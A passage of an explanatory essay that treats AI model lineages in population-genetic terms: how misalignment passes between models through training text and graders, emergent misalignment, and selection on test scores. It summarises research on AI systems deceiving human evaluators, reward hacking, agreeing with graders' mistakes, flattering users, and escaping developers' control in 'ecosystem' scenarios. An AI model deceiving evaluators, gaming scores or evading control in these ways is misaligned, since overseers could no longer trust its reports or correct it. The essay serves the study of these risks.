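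| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and part of that effect survived later training. After all four models had gone through the same fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour a model has seen often may be easier to correct in later training.

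This suggests that an old model could affect a successor even if the two share no weights or developer. If news stories and research papers describe the old model's misconduct, later models will be trained on them. However, Tice and colleagues did not test reports about a particular predecessor, and a model's choice between two written options may not predict its actions.

### Graders, and the difference between copying and designing

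Askin and colleagues measured how much a model can pass on by grading alone. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only gives the probability that it would have chosen each word. Training then moves the student towards words to which the teacher gave a high probability. With a misaligned teacher, whose own answers were misaligned 83.3% of the time, one student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%. Training on text the teacher had written raised the student's rate less, to 57.6%.

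In a separate test, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before they could affect its training, which left 80–85% of the answers, and the student became just as misaligned. Changing the subject made more difference, as the student's misalignment rate reached only 24.5% when it practised on mathematics problems. These results probably overstate what ordinary grading passes on. A typical grader gives one mark for a whole answer, which carries far less information than a score for every word, and the teacher and student in these tests also started from the same model.

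Askin and colleagues also used one model to write the training answers and another to supervise the student. The student's rate of misaligned answers depended much more on the supervisor than on the writer. When the supervisor had been trained on bad medical tutoring, the student gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever model had written the text. When the supervisor had been trained on bad sports summaries, the rate was 13% or 16%, depending on the writer.

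A system can therefore be a parent in two ways. A copied parent supplies material that goes into the successor, such as weights or training text. A designing parent decides what the successor will be like by choosing the data, writing the code or grading the answers. A dog breeder acts as a designing parent by choosing which dogs mate, but the puppies inherit none of the breeder's genes. The analogy fails where training can pass a designer's own habits to the successor, as happened with the misaligned supervisors.

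One model can be both the copied parent and the designing parent, and several models can share these roles. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, every generation got its weights from the original model and its data from the previous generation, so it had two copied parents, and the researchers were the designers. The formulas for drift and the ratchet describe copied material. A designing parent's flaw can enter every successor it works on, including those whose copied parents never had the flaw, so it acts more like a source of repeated mutation than a single inherited mutation.

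### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best record of real AI lineages comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees from what developers declared about the origins of their models. One tree starts from an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own.

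Families vary widely in size. The dataset contains 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings. These totals imply that the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings, compared with about one in the Wright–Fisher model. As with the elephant seals, this inequality in family size lowers Ne. Most lines are short. Only about 21% of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. The deepest families reach nearly 40 generations when other kinds of derivation are included.

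To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as licence, language and task. Relatives were much more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each child changed 15% of its traits at random, it would match its parent on 85% of them but a sibling on only about 72%, because both siblings would have changed. The greater likeness between siblings means they had changed in the same direction.

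A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases, and when it did, it was usually more permissive. Laufer and colleagues found a single ordering of the 20 most common licences that 84% of the changes followed, compared with about half if changes were random. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, also mostly in one direction. Models that listed many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

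The study took these traits from descriptions of the models, and developers can change a licence without changing the weights. It therefore provides little evidence of how often behaviour changes. It does show that people who adapt models make similar choices, as parents would if they designed their offspring with similar aims, so the changes are not independent.

### Reconstructing lineages

Many developers do not say where a model came from, so researchers have tried to infer it from the models themselves. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *Inferring the Phylogeny of Large Language Models*, used a method from genetics. They gave 99 models the same unfinished texts, treated each text as a gene and each continuation as a variant of it, and drew a tree from the differences. The tree grouped most models into their known families.

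Yax and colleagues also found two ways the biological method fails. Biologists usually build trees from living species whose common ancestors are extinct, but an old AI model can still be in use beside its descendants, and the method wrongly puts it at the tip of a branch. Separate species also tend to become less alike over time, whereas fine-tuning on similar data makes unrelated models more alike. The method placed OpenAI's GPT-3 among models from other organisations, possibly because they had all been trained on some of the same web pages.

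Ogawa and colleagues' method can also identify which of two related models is the parent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and its children partly keep this increase. A model that shows the increase for mathematics alone may therefore be the parent of one that shows it for mathematics and translation. On 25 small trees with known histories, their main method found the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% with similar ones, compared with about 17% for guessing.

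The method assumes that every model has exactly one parent, the model whose weights its training started from, and that no ancestor is missing. Real records break both assumptions. The newsletter ComplexityThoughts describes the Model Atlas, a map of public models by Horwitz and colleagues. The map has to be a network because merged models combine the weights of several parents. Much of the ancestry is also undocumented. A model can also have one parent for weights and another for data. In the owl experiment, all ten generations started from the same original weights, so they are siblings by Ogawa and colleagues' definition.

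### Four definitions of a generation

A generation could mean a new main training run, any further training of existing weights, a public release, or one round of research in which AI systems do most of the work of producing a successor. The table applies each definition to three awkward cases and gives a rough count of generations so far.

| Definition | Two products from one base model | An old model that grades new ones | A successor trained from scratch by a predecessor | Generations so far |
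|---|---|---|---|---|
| New main training run | Same generation | An ancestor several generations back | Next generation | Probably six to nine in OpenAI's GPT line |
| Further training of existing weights | Siblings | Not an ancestor | Start of a new lineage | Up to nearly 40 on Hugging Face |
| Public release | Successive generations if released in turn | An ancestor several generations back | Next generation once released | Perhaps a few dozen in the GPT line |
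| Round of AI-led research | Depends on whether one round made both | A designing parent in each round that uses it | Next generation | None complete for a frontier model |

Release dates are a poor guide to inheritance. If a company makes a chat assistant and a coding tool from the same base model and launches the tool six months later, the tool may have inherited nothing from the assistant. A release affects inheritance mainly by letting a model's output spread to the public web, and later models may be trained on it.

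A round of further training is the natural generation for a flaw carried in weights, but "round" needs a precise definition. Tice and colleagues' models went through three more stages of training after the first, which would count as three generations before anyone had used them. It also matters whether each round starts from the previous model's weights. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs to see whether traits such as sycophancy and misanthropy would grow. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded, in some runs over 20 rounds. With one kind of training on synthetic documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

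Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept the weights from round to round and trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Restarting each round from the original weights mostly stopped this growth. A count of generations used to track trait growth should therefore include only rounds that pass on the weights.

A definition based on weights fails for a successor trained from scratch. If an older model wrote the successor's data and training code and graded its answers, it could have passed on many flaws, yet a record based on weights would show no relationship between the two. Counting each new main training run as a generation handles this case better. Such a run replaces all the weights, so any flaw the successor inherits must have come through another channel.

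A reused grader is hard to fit into any definition of a generation because it can be a parent to several generations. The average interval between parent and offspring, which biologists use for bacteria, works here if we calculate it separately for each channel. Suppose a company makes a new model every year using data from the previous one, but keeps the same grader for three years. The average interval is one year for flaws in the data and two years for flaws in the grader (the mean of one, two and three). If testers remove a flaw that the second model inherited from the grader, training with the same grader can reintroduce it in the third.

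Defining a generation as a round of AI-led research would best match the worry about systems that build their successors, but no such round has been completed yet. For now, the main training run is the most useful unit for frontier lineages, and further training of the same weights is a better unit for families descended from an open model.

Companies rarely say which products had their own main training run, so we can only estimate the number of runs in the GPT line. OpenAI published the first GPT in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, an average of one new numbered model about every 19 months. At that pace, the line would have had about six main runs by late 2026, or eight or nine if the pace doubled after GPT-4.

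So few generations leave little time for harmful changes to accumulate slowly. In simple models of drift, harmful changes too mild for selection to affect become fixed at a rate of about U per generation, whatever the size of the population. Nine generations would add an average of 0.09 harmful changes with U at 0.01, as in the example of the 100 bacteria, and 90 with U at 10.

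## What counts as a mutation, and how often one occurs

Over so few generations, the damage a lineage accumulates depends mostly on how many new flaws each generation adds. Copying a file of weights adds practically none, because a computer can check the copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, and copy the file again if they don't match. At the error rate in the earlier bacterial example, one in 10 million sites, a copy of a model with 100 billion weights would contain about 10,000 wrong weights, whereas a normal copy contains none.

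New flaws come from training and from deliberate changes, such as new data, new code or a new grader, though the flaws themselves may be unintended. At least three things could be called a mutation: a changed weight, a changed design choice, and a new behavioural flaw.

### Weights, design choices and flaws

Counting each changed weight as a mutation gives absurd results, even though a changed weight looks most like a changed letter of DNA. A main training run sets every weight from scratch, and full fine-tuning slightly changes nearly all of them, so u, the error rate per copied site, would be close to 1. In Eigen's formula for the error threshold, the chance of an accurate copy is (1 − u)^L, where L is the number of sites. For a model with billions of weights, that chance would be practically zero. Developers could then never preserve a good model through fine-tuning, but they routinely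 do.

No weight has a correct value on its own, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide to harm. Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, together with their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. Rounding the weights alters nearly all of them, usually with little effect on behaviour. By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work that made models broadly misaligned by training a very small addition to the weights.

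Changed design choices are easier to count. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) gives examples from the logs of an AI agent that repeatedly edited the code for training a small language model. One edit raised a setting from 0.95 to 0.97 in the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. Another changed the type of layer that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range. A third had the model train on longer passages, fewer at a time. Later versions can inherit each of these edits through the code. But u would then be the proportion of design choices that developers change in each generation, and they can make it as high or low as they like. L would also be undefined, because the list of possible choices has no fixed length.

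For U, the number of changes per offspring, the best mutation to count is a new behavioural flaw, such as a tendency to agree with users' mistakes. This count needs no list of sites and can include flaws that arrive through data, code or a grader, but it depends on which behaviours developers test.

Design changes still matter for estimating U. If producing a successor takes n changes, and each introduces p lasting flaws on average, then U = n × p. With 10,000 changes, U is 10 if one change in 1,000 introduces a lasting flaw, and 0.01 if one in a million does.

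### How often a changed component does harm

Biologists call the spread of mutations' effects, from lethal through neutral to beneficial, the distribution of fitness effects. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) builds such a distribution for AI designs from 935 ablations in 161 papers. An ablation removes or alters only one component of a model to measure its contribution. Spiro divided the change in performance by the original performance and treated the result as a counterpart of s.

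Of the 568 major ablations, which removed a component entirely, 68% were harmful, 19% neutral and 13% beneficial. Of the minor ablations, such as changing a setting, 51% were harmful and 32% neutral. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1% to 6% of mutations were beneficial. Spiro attributes the difference to directed search by engineers.

That explanation is doubtful, because developers would not normally ship a finished design with a part removed. Researchers run ablations largely to show that each part of a design is useful, so they expect most removals to do harm. The 68% is therefore weak evidence about the changes developers make when trying to improve a model.

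The biological data have problems too. For most of the organisms, Spiro had only summary statistics and generated artificial samples from them. The reported similarities in the shape of the distributions are therefore between real AI data and reconstructed biological data, although the percentages do not depend on the artificial samples. Spiro also acknowledges that a similar shape appears when programmers insert small errors into software to check their tests, so the shape may be common to any system built from many working parts.

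The AI data are also inconsistent. Spiro collected 140 ablations by hand and had a language model extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected ablations was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ones. Spiro attributes this to the hand-collected set containing only removals, while the extracted set also included substitutions that improved performance. But if all 140 were removals, they belong among the 568 major ablations, and about 17% of the remaining 428 must have been beneficial. That is a large difference from zero for the same kind of change. Extraction mistakes could account for some of it, for example if the language model misinterpreted measures such as error rate, where a higher number means a worse model.

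Spiro found that very mild changes made up a smaller share of harmful changes than they do in fruit flies, mice or humans. This would be good news if it held for real development, because mild mutations are the ones that escape selection. But the share may look small only because papers leave out ablations that made almost no difference.

Records of AI agents trying to improve machine-learning code are closer to real development, because they contain changes meant to be kept. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed public logs in which agents started from the code behind published papers and tried to raise its score. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, by only 0.3%. The rest were counted as failures, a category that includes crashes and changes that made no difference as well as harmful changes. In a smaller experiment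 in *TDAD* (2026), an agent worked on a tool for coding agents, and 4 of 15 changes were accepted.

A single score can hide side effects, so *ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tracked two desirable behaviours that tend to conflict. For an image classifier, these were accuracy on familiar images and appropriate uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. Late in the search, when the agents saw only an overall score, 7.2% of their changes improved both behaviours and 29.0% worsened both. The models were small and the behaviours technical, but a developer who looks only at a large model's headline score can miss side effects in the same way.

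### Emergent misalignment

Training can alter much more than developers intended. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, even advising users to electrocute themselves. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task produces misaligned behaviour well outside it.

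*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

The paper's experiments, on a model with 14 billion weights, suggest that the fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model. Blocking certain patterns in the model's internal activity during fine-tuning reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding those patterns to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Such a flaw resembles an existing gene that a mutation switches on. Earlier models in the lineage may have carried it without showing it, so it is hard to say in which generation it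 arose.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that induce the effect, such as incorrect financial advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on other subjects. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The most affected model also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, which suggests that the content of the answers causes the misbehaviour, rather than fine-tuning itself. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

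Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two models with extra safety training that had resisted every attack in a test. After the models were fine-tuned on just 100 ordinary examples, 59.6% of the attacks succeeded against one and 85.7% against the other, while two other skills declined much less. This fine-tuning changed all the weights, whereas Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which may be why their harmless controls barely changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models can also become less safe when trained on their own generated data, even when the data contain nothing openly harmful.

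These effects complicate the use of U, because one change can introduce several flaws together. Haigh's model of the ratchet assumes that mutations arrive independently, so when U is 1, an offspring has a chance of e^(−1), or about 37%, of acquiring none. Suppose instead that one training run in ten introduces ten flaws at once and the others introduce none. The average is still 1, but 90% of the offspring have no new flaws. For the same U, clustering leaves more undamaged candidates to choose from, along with a few very bad ones that should be easier to spot.

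The count also depends on how finely the tests divide behaviour. If one bad dataset makes a model both deceptive and abusive, that could count as one flaw or two. Most studies report only a single rate, often from eight standard questions. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2 on their scale. Models trained on insecure code had a discrimination score that had risen by 0.18, but their average rate on the standard questions was zero, so a developer who relied on those questions would have recorded no new flaw.

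### Faults in code written by AI

The largest body of evidence on how often changes go wrong concerns ordinary software. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it merges into the shared code. If the change then causes trouble, programmers fix it or revert it, which restores the earlier version.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later fixes to specific changes in public projects. A language model judged whether each fix corrected the original change, and it agreed with a human annotator about as well as two annotators agreed with each other. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared reverts of changes made by five coding agents and by people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also covers reverts, but of commits, the smaller units that make up a pull request.

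| Measure | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% (OpenAI Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Commit reverted (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) | 1.1% (Claude Code) | 1.6% |

AI code did better or worse than human code depending on the measure and the product. Within the same projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimated that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI code as for human code, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. Kraishan found that products differed more from each other than AI differed from people. Kraishan's rates are high partly because the method looked for any revert affecting the file that a pull request had changed most, and some of those reverts probably undid other changes. People may also give agents easier tasks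 than they keep for themselves. The pull requests in both studies date from July 2025 or earlier, so the agents that wrote them were far less capable than those of late 2026.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide more recent data in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026. The share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. AI-written changes were larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41, but the share of reverts declined slightly across the company. Developers also did not follow their AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that both measures miss some defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

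All these figures describe code that had already gone through the project's checks, if it used any. Biologists similarly measure mutation rates after the cell has proofread its new DNA. Checks made while a candidate is being built can therefore count as part of what determines U, and choosing between finished candidates can count as selection.

Human review of code is declining. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from AI developers, which is more relevant here. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship, and human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. Automated review may make up for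 this, but we cannot tell from revert rates alone, because people revert only the faults they notice.

Unnoticed faults matter most for a lineage. A bug that crashes a training run causes a delay until somebody fixes it, but a bug that mislabels 1% of the examples of honest answers might pass into every later model. A fix rate of 3.68% is not an estimate of p. It could be far too high, because most faults in ordinary software don't affect how a model behaves, or too low, because it leaves out every fault that nobody found within 30 days.

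### Directed and random change

Mutations in DNA are random in that they do not arise because the organism needs them. Developers, however, change a model because they expect an improvement, which should reduce the number of flaws per change. In the logs that Ji and Ding studied, 70% of early changes helped, far more than random edits to working code could achieve.

The advantage shrinks as a design improves. Ji and Ding asked language models which of two proposed changes would help more, and counted an answer only if it stayed the same when the order of the options changed. These answers were right 82.8% of the time at the start of a run, but only 56.9% of the time after three or more successful changes. Guessing would give 50%. A record of similar past attempts and their results raised this later accuracy to 83.5%.

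Directing changes also works only for behaviour that somebody measures. When Xu and colleagues showed agents measurements of both conflicting behaviours and a description of the conflict, changes that worsened both behaviours fell from 29.0% to 20.7% of the total, and changes that improved both rose from 7.2% to 13.1%. A change aimed at one behaviour can have a nearly random effect on another. For flaws that no test covers, p may be no lower under directed development than under undirected change.

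There is some evidence that the steps are larger. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes had more lines than other changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Lines and commits are crude measures of a step's size, however, because replacing a training dataset may take one line of code and alter a model's behaviour more than changing a thousand lines elsewhere.

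Even if directing changes lowers p, U can rise because AI makes it easier to make many changes. If p fell tenfold and n rose a hundredfold, U would be ten times as large. At the company in He and colleagues' study, total pull requests grew 3.1 times, and reverts per developer increased even though reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes. Whether this raises U for an AI lineage depends on how many of the extra changes go into each successor, and on whether each generation takes less time.

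Directed changes are also more likely to introduce the same flaw into several candidates. Random mutations seldom hit the same site in two siblings, but a team that trusts a faulty dataset may use it for every candidate, and models trained on another model's output can all distort it in the same way. Even if candidates had few flaws on average, developers would have none without the shared flaw to choose from.

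### Measured and unmeasured parts of U

Nobody has measured U for a line of frontier models. The available evidence covers some of its components:

| Component | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per generation (n) | Merged code at a few companies | Changes to data, graders and training settings |
| Faults per code change | Fixes and reverts, at roughly 1% to 15% of changes | Faults that nobody noticed, and the share that affect a model's behaviour |
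| Flaws per fine-tuning run | Effects of datasets chosen to cause misalignment, and of harmless ones | How often developers use harmful data by accident |
| Flaws per main training run | Small models trained on different text | Any count for a frontier model |

The most direct way to measure U would be to copy the mutation experiments on yeast. Researchers would make many successors from one parent in the ordinary way, keep all of them, good or bad, and count the flaws that the parent lacked. This is affordable for fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues produced 104 fine-tuned models and compared each with its parent, but they chose datasets that cause misalignment. The same experiment with the data that companies normally use would give an estimate of U, at least for the behaviours tested. Repeating a frontier model's main training run dozens of times would cost far too much, so developers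 have to estimate the average for those generations from only one or a few offspring.

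## What selection acts on, and how strongly

A new flaw stays in a lineage only if developers keep a candidate that has it. They choose candidates mainly on test results, and a test may measure something quite different from the harm a flaw does to users.

In biology, a mutation counts as harmful only if its carriers leave fewer offspring, so harmful mutations are selected against by definition. The selection coefficient, s, measures that reduction in offspring. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to leaving offspring is having developers build successors from it, and developers build on systems that score well. The value of s for a flaw therefore depends on how the flaw affects the system's scores.

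### Harm and visibility

| Kind of flaw | Example | s against the flaw | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal it | The model writes code that does not run | Close to 1 | Developers repair or drop the candidate |
| Tests miss it | The model gives dangerous advice on a rare kind of request | Near zero, however great the harm | The flaw spreads or disappears by chance |
| It raises scores | The model agrees with its graders' mistakes | Negative | The flaw spreads |
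| It appears only after release | The model's advice proves wrong over months of use | Near zero before release, perhaps large afterwards | A successor may inherit the flaw before anyone notices |

The Price equation, a standard result that Harris uses to introduce the biological theory, makes the separation exact. Let z be the harm that a system does and f its fitness, here the number of successors that developers build from it. From one generation to the next, average harm changes by

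Cov(f/f̄, z) + the average change in z between parent and offspring

where f̄ is average fitness, and the second term gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The covariance is negative if the more harmful systems leave fewer successors. If harm has no bearing on which candidates developers keep, the covariance is zero on average, whether the flaw causes spelling mistakes or deaths. Average harm then depends only on the flaws that each round of training adds or removes.

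Suppose two of ten candidates have a flaw that the tests cannot reveal, and developers keep the top scorer. The chance that the winner has the flaw is 20%, just as a neutral mutation at a frequency of 20% has a 20% chance of fixation.

User complaints can lead to selection against a flaw that appears after release, but they may come too late for the next generation. A company might release a model in January, use it to write training data for its successor in February, and learn in March that it gives bad advice about medicines. Withdrawing the model would not remove its advice from the training data. Release can also turn a neutral flaw into an advantage. If users prefer flattering replies and the company builds on its most popular model, s becomes negative once the public starts using the models.

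### How small a difference a test can detect

Even when a flaw lowers scores, chance can hide it, because every test has a finite number of items. Suppose a flaw reduces a model's true pass rate from 51% to 50%. To detect the difference, developers would have to give each model n items, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

and p1 and p2 are the two pass rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. The answer is about 39,000 items per model. For a difference of a tenth of a point it is about 3.9 million, because n grows with the square of the precision.

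Testing two models on the same items reduces the number of items needed to detect a difference between them, because some items are easy for both and others are hard for both. If the models' results differ on only 10% of the items, about 7,800 items are enough to detect a one-point difference in score.

Developers can, however, keep whichever candidate scores higher without waiting for a statistically significant result. The table shows how often this picks the sound candidate over the flawed one, and the resulting s, when their true pass rates are 51% and 50% and they answer separate sets of items. For example, if the flawed candidate wins 33% of contests and the sound one wins 67%, the flawed one leaves about half as many successors, so s is about 0.5.

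| Items per candidate | Chance of keeping the sound candidate | s against the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 0.91 |
| 39,000 | 99.7% | above 0.99 |

These values are large by biological standards. Even the 100-item test gives an s ten times the 0.02 in the earlier ratchet example, because keeping only the winner turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in offspring. But selection outweighs drift only when s is well above 1/Ne, and 1/Ne is also large when there are few candidates.

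The calculation assumes the candidates are otherwise equal, which they seldom are. Suppose unrelated differences give the candidates' true pass rates a standard deviation of 3 points. The sound candidate would be selected only 59% of the time, even on a test with unlimited items, and s could not exceed about 0.3. A flaw that lowers the pass rate by one point can easily survive in a candidate that is three points better for some other reason.

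Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − 0.00001)^n. This falls to 5% at about 300,000 trials, so developers would need that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a million uses a day, the model would fail about ten times a day. Seeing one failure would also give developers little basis for choosing which candidate to keep. They would need about 2.4 million trials of each model to distinguish this one from one that fails twice as often, with the same 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting the difference as before.

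Automated testing makes that many trials affordable for short tasks, but a person or a program has to check the results. If an automated grader wrongly reports a failure in one trial out of 1,000, 300,000 trials will produce about 300 false reports and three real ones. The trials must also be independent. A set of 300,000 trials made by rewording a few hundred requests may never produce the conditions that cause the failure, such as the standing instructions that brought out the preference for owls in the experiment by Vo and colleagues.

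### Flaws that raise scores

More test items reduce noise, but they do not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how quickly a population can deteriorate under such a score. Each population had 20 agents that answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given before each question.

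Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. Another charged one unit for each token of output, whether or not the answer was correct. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Agents that worked through the sum step by step tended to be more accurate but used more tokens. An agent using 309 tokens a round would lose 209 units each round and go bankrupt in the fifth. The prompts that survived included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

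Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%, though not statistically significantly. The rewording of prompts therefore did not cause the collapse in accuracy in the token market. The agents did not set out to cheat either, because they had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid them.

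The researchers chose arithmetic because they knew models do better at it when they write out their reasoning, and no customer in the token market checked the answers. A real developer would notice accuracy falling to 10%. The result is more worrying for qualities that developers don't measure and that decline when developers select for something else, such as low cost.

Harris considers a flaw that raises scores directly, the deception of human evaluators. In this part of Harris's model, a program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deception:

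f = fC + fD

Capability and deception are also inherited independently, so a deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. The result further assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has a fixed minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. The second condition, which Harris calls η-locking, ensures that the population never loses the best designs it has found.

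Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest value that the programs can reach. Fitness is the sum of two independent parts, capability and deception, so it is highest only when both are at their maximum. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 2. A fully capable, honest line of locked copies has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable, fully deceptive line has a fitness of 12. If the lines start at the same size, the honest line will be 16% as large as the deceptive one after ten generations, and about 1% as large after 25.

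Harris's theorem describes the long run and doesn't predict when deception would take over. It also assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to make fD negative, selection would favour honesty by the same reasoning. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a more capable system is probably better at deceiving people.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective, automated criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Deceiving human evaluators would then bring no advantage. Harris accepts that systems might still evolve to exploit faults in the automated score (reward hacking). This remedy is also hard to apply to qualities such as honesty, because a person or another model usually has to judge them, and a system may be able to deceive either.

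### Scoring by agreement

Using models as graders creates a further problem if the only standard is what other models say. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, examined this in a simulation of 60 agents over 80 generations. The agents were not language models. Each was a string of 12 genes, and the value of one gene could depend on the others, so a population could get stuck on a combination that was better than similar ones but far from the best. An agent's score was

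g × true fitness + (1 − g) × conformity

where conformity is agreement with the rest of the population, and g is the weight given to the truth.

When true fitness counted towards the score, the population came close to the best possible combination. When Gilestro removed true fitness from the score by setting g to zero, the population converged on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro says this version "fails by construction", since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement, so the simulation is not evidence that real graders behave this way. The size of the shortfall also means little, because Gilestro did not vary the mutation and selection schemes.

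The formula is more useful for intermediate cases, in which developers check some answers against known results and leave the rest to models. Suppose a change improves an agent's true fitness but reduces its conformity to the consensus. With g at 0.1, the score rises only if the gain in true fitness is more than nine times the loss in conformity. A change with a smaller gain would lower the score, and selection would remove it despite the improvement in true fitness.

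### Who does the selecting

No organism in nature sets the criterion for its own survival, but Gilestro writes that the criterion in a population of models "is written by whoever runs it". Philosophers and biologists disagree about how much protection this control gives and how long people will keep it.

The dispute began when Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will produce selfish AI systems. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet these conditions if companies copy successful systems and abandon the rest. Hendrycks therefore considers the danger a matter of degree rather than speculation.

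The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, which dog breeding also meets. Selection by people who can plan ahead need not produce selfishness, because they can choose traits such as obedience. In an article on the website Human Progress, Boudry treats control over reproduction as the mark of domestication. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

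In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, which have already appeared in experiments with simple digital organisms.

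The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals, because animal breeders selected traits that did not affect their ability to control reproduction, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system escape control. Any imperfect control would also favour the systems best able to evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

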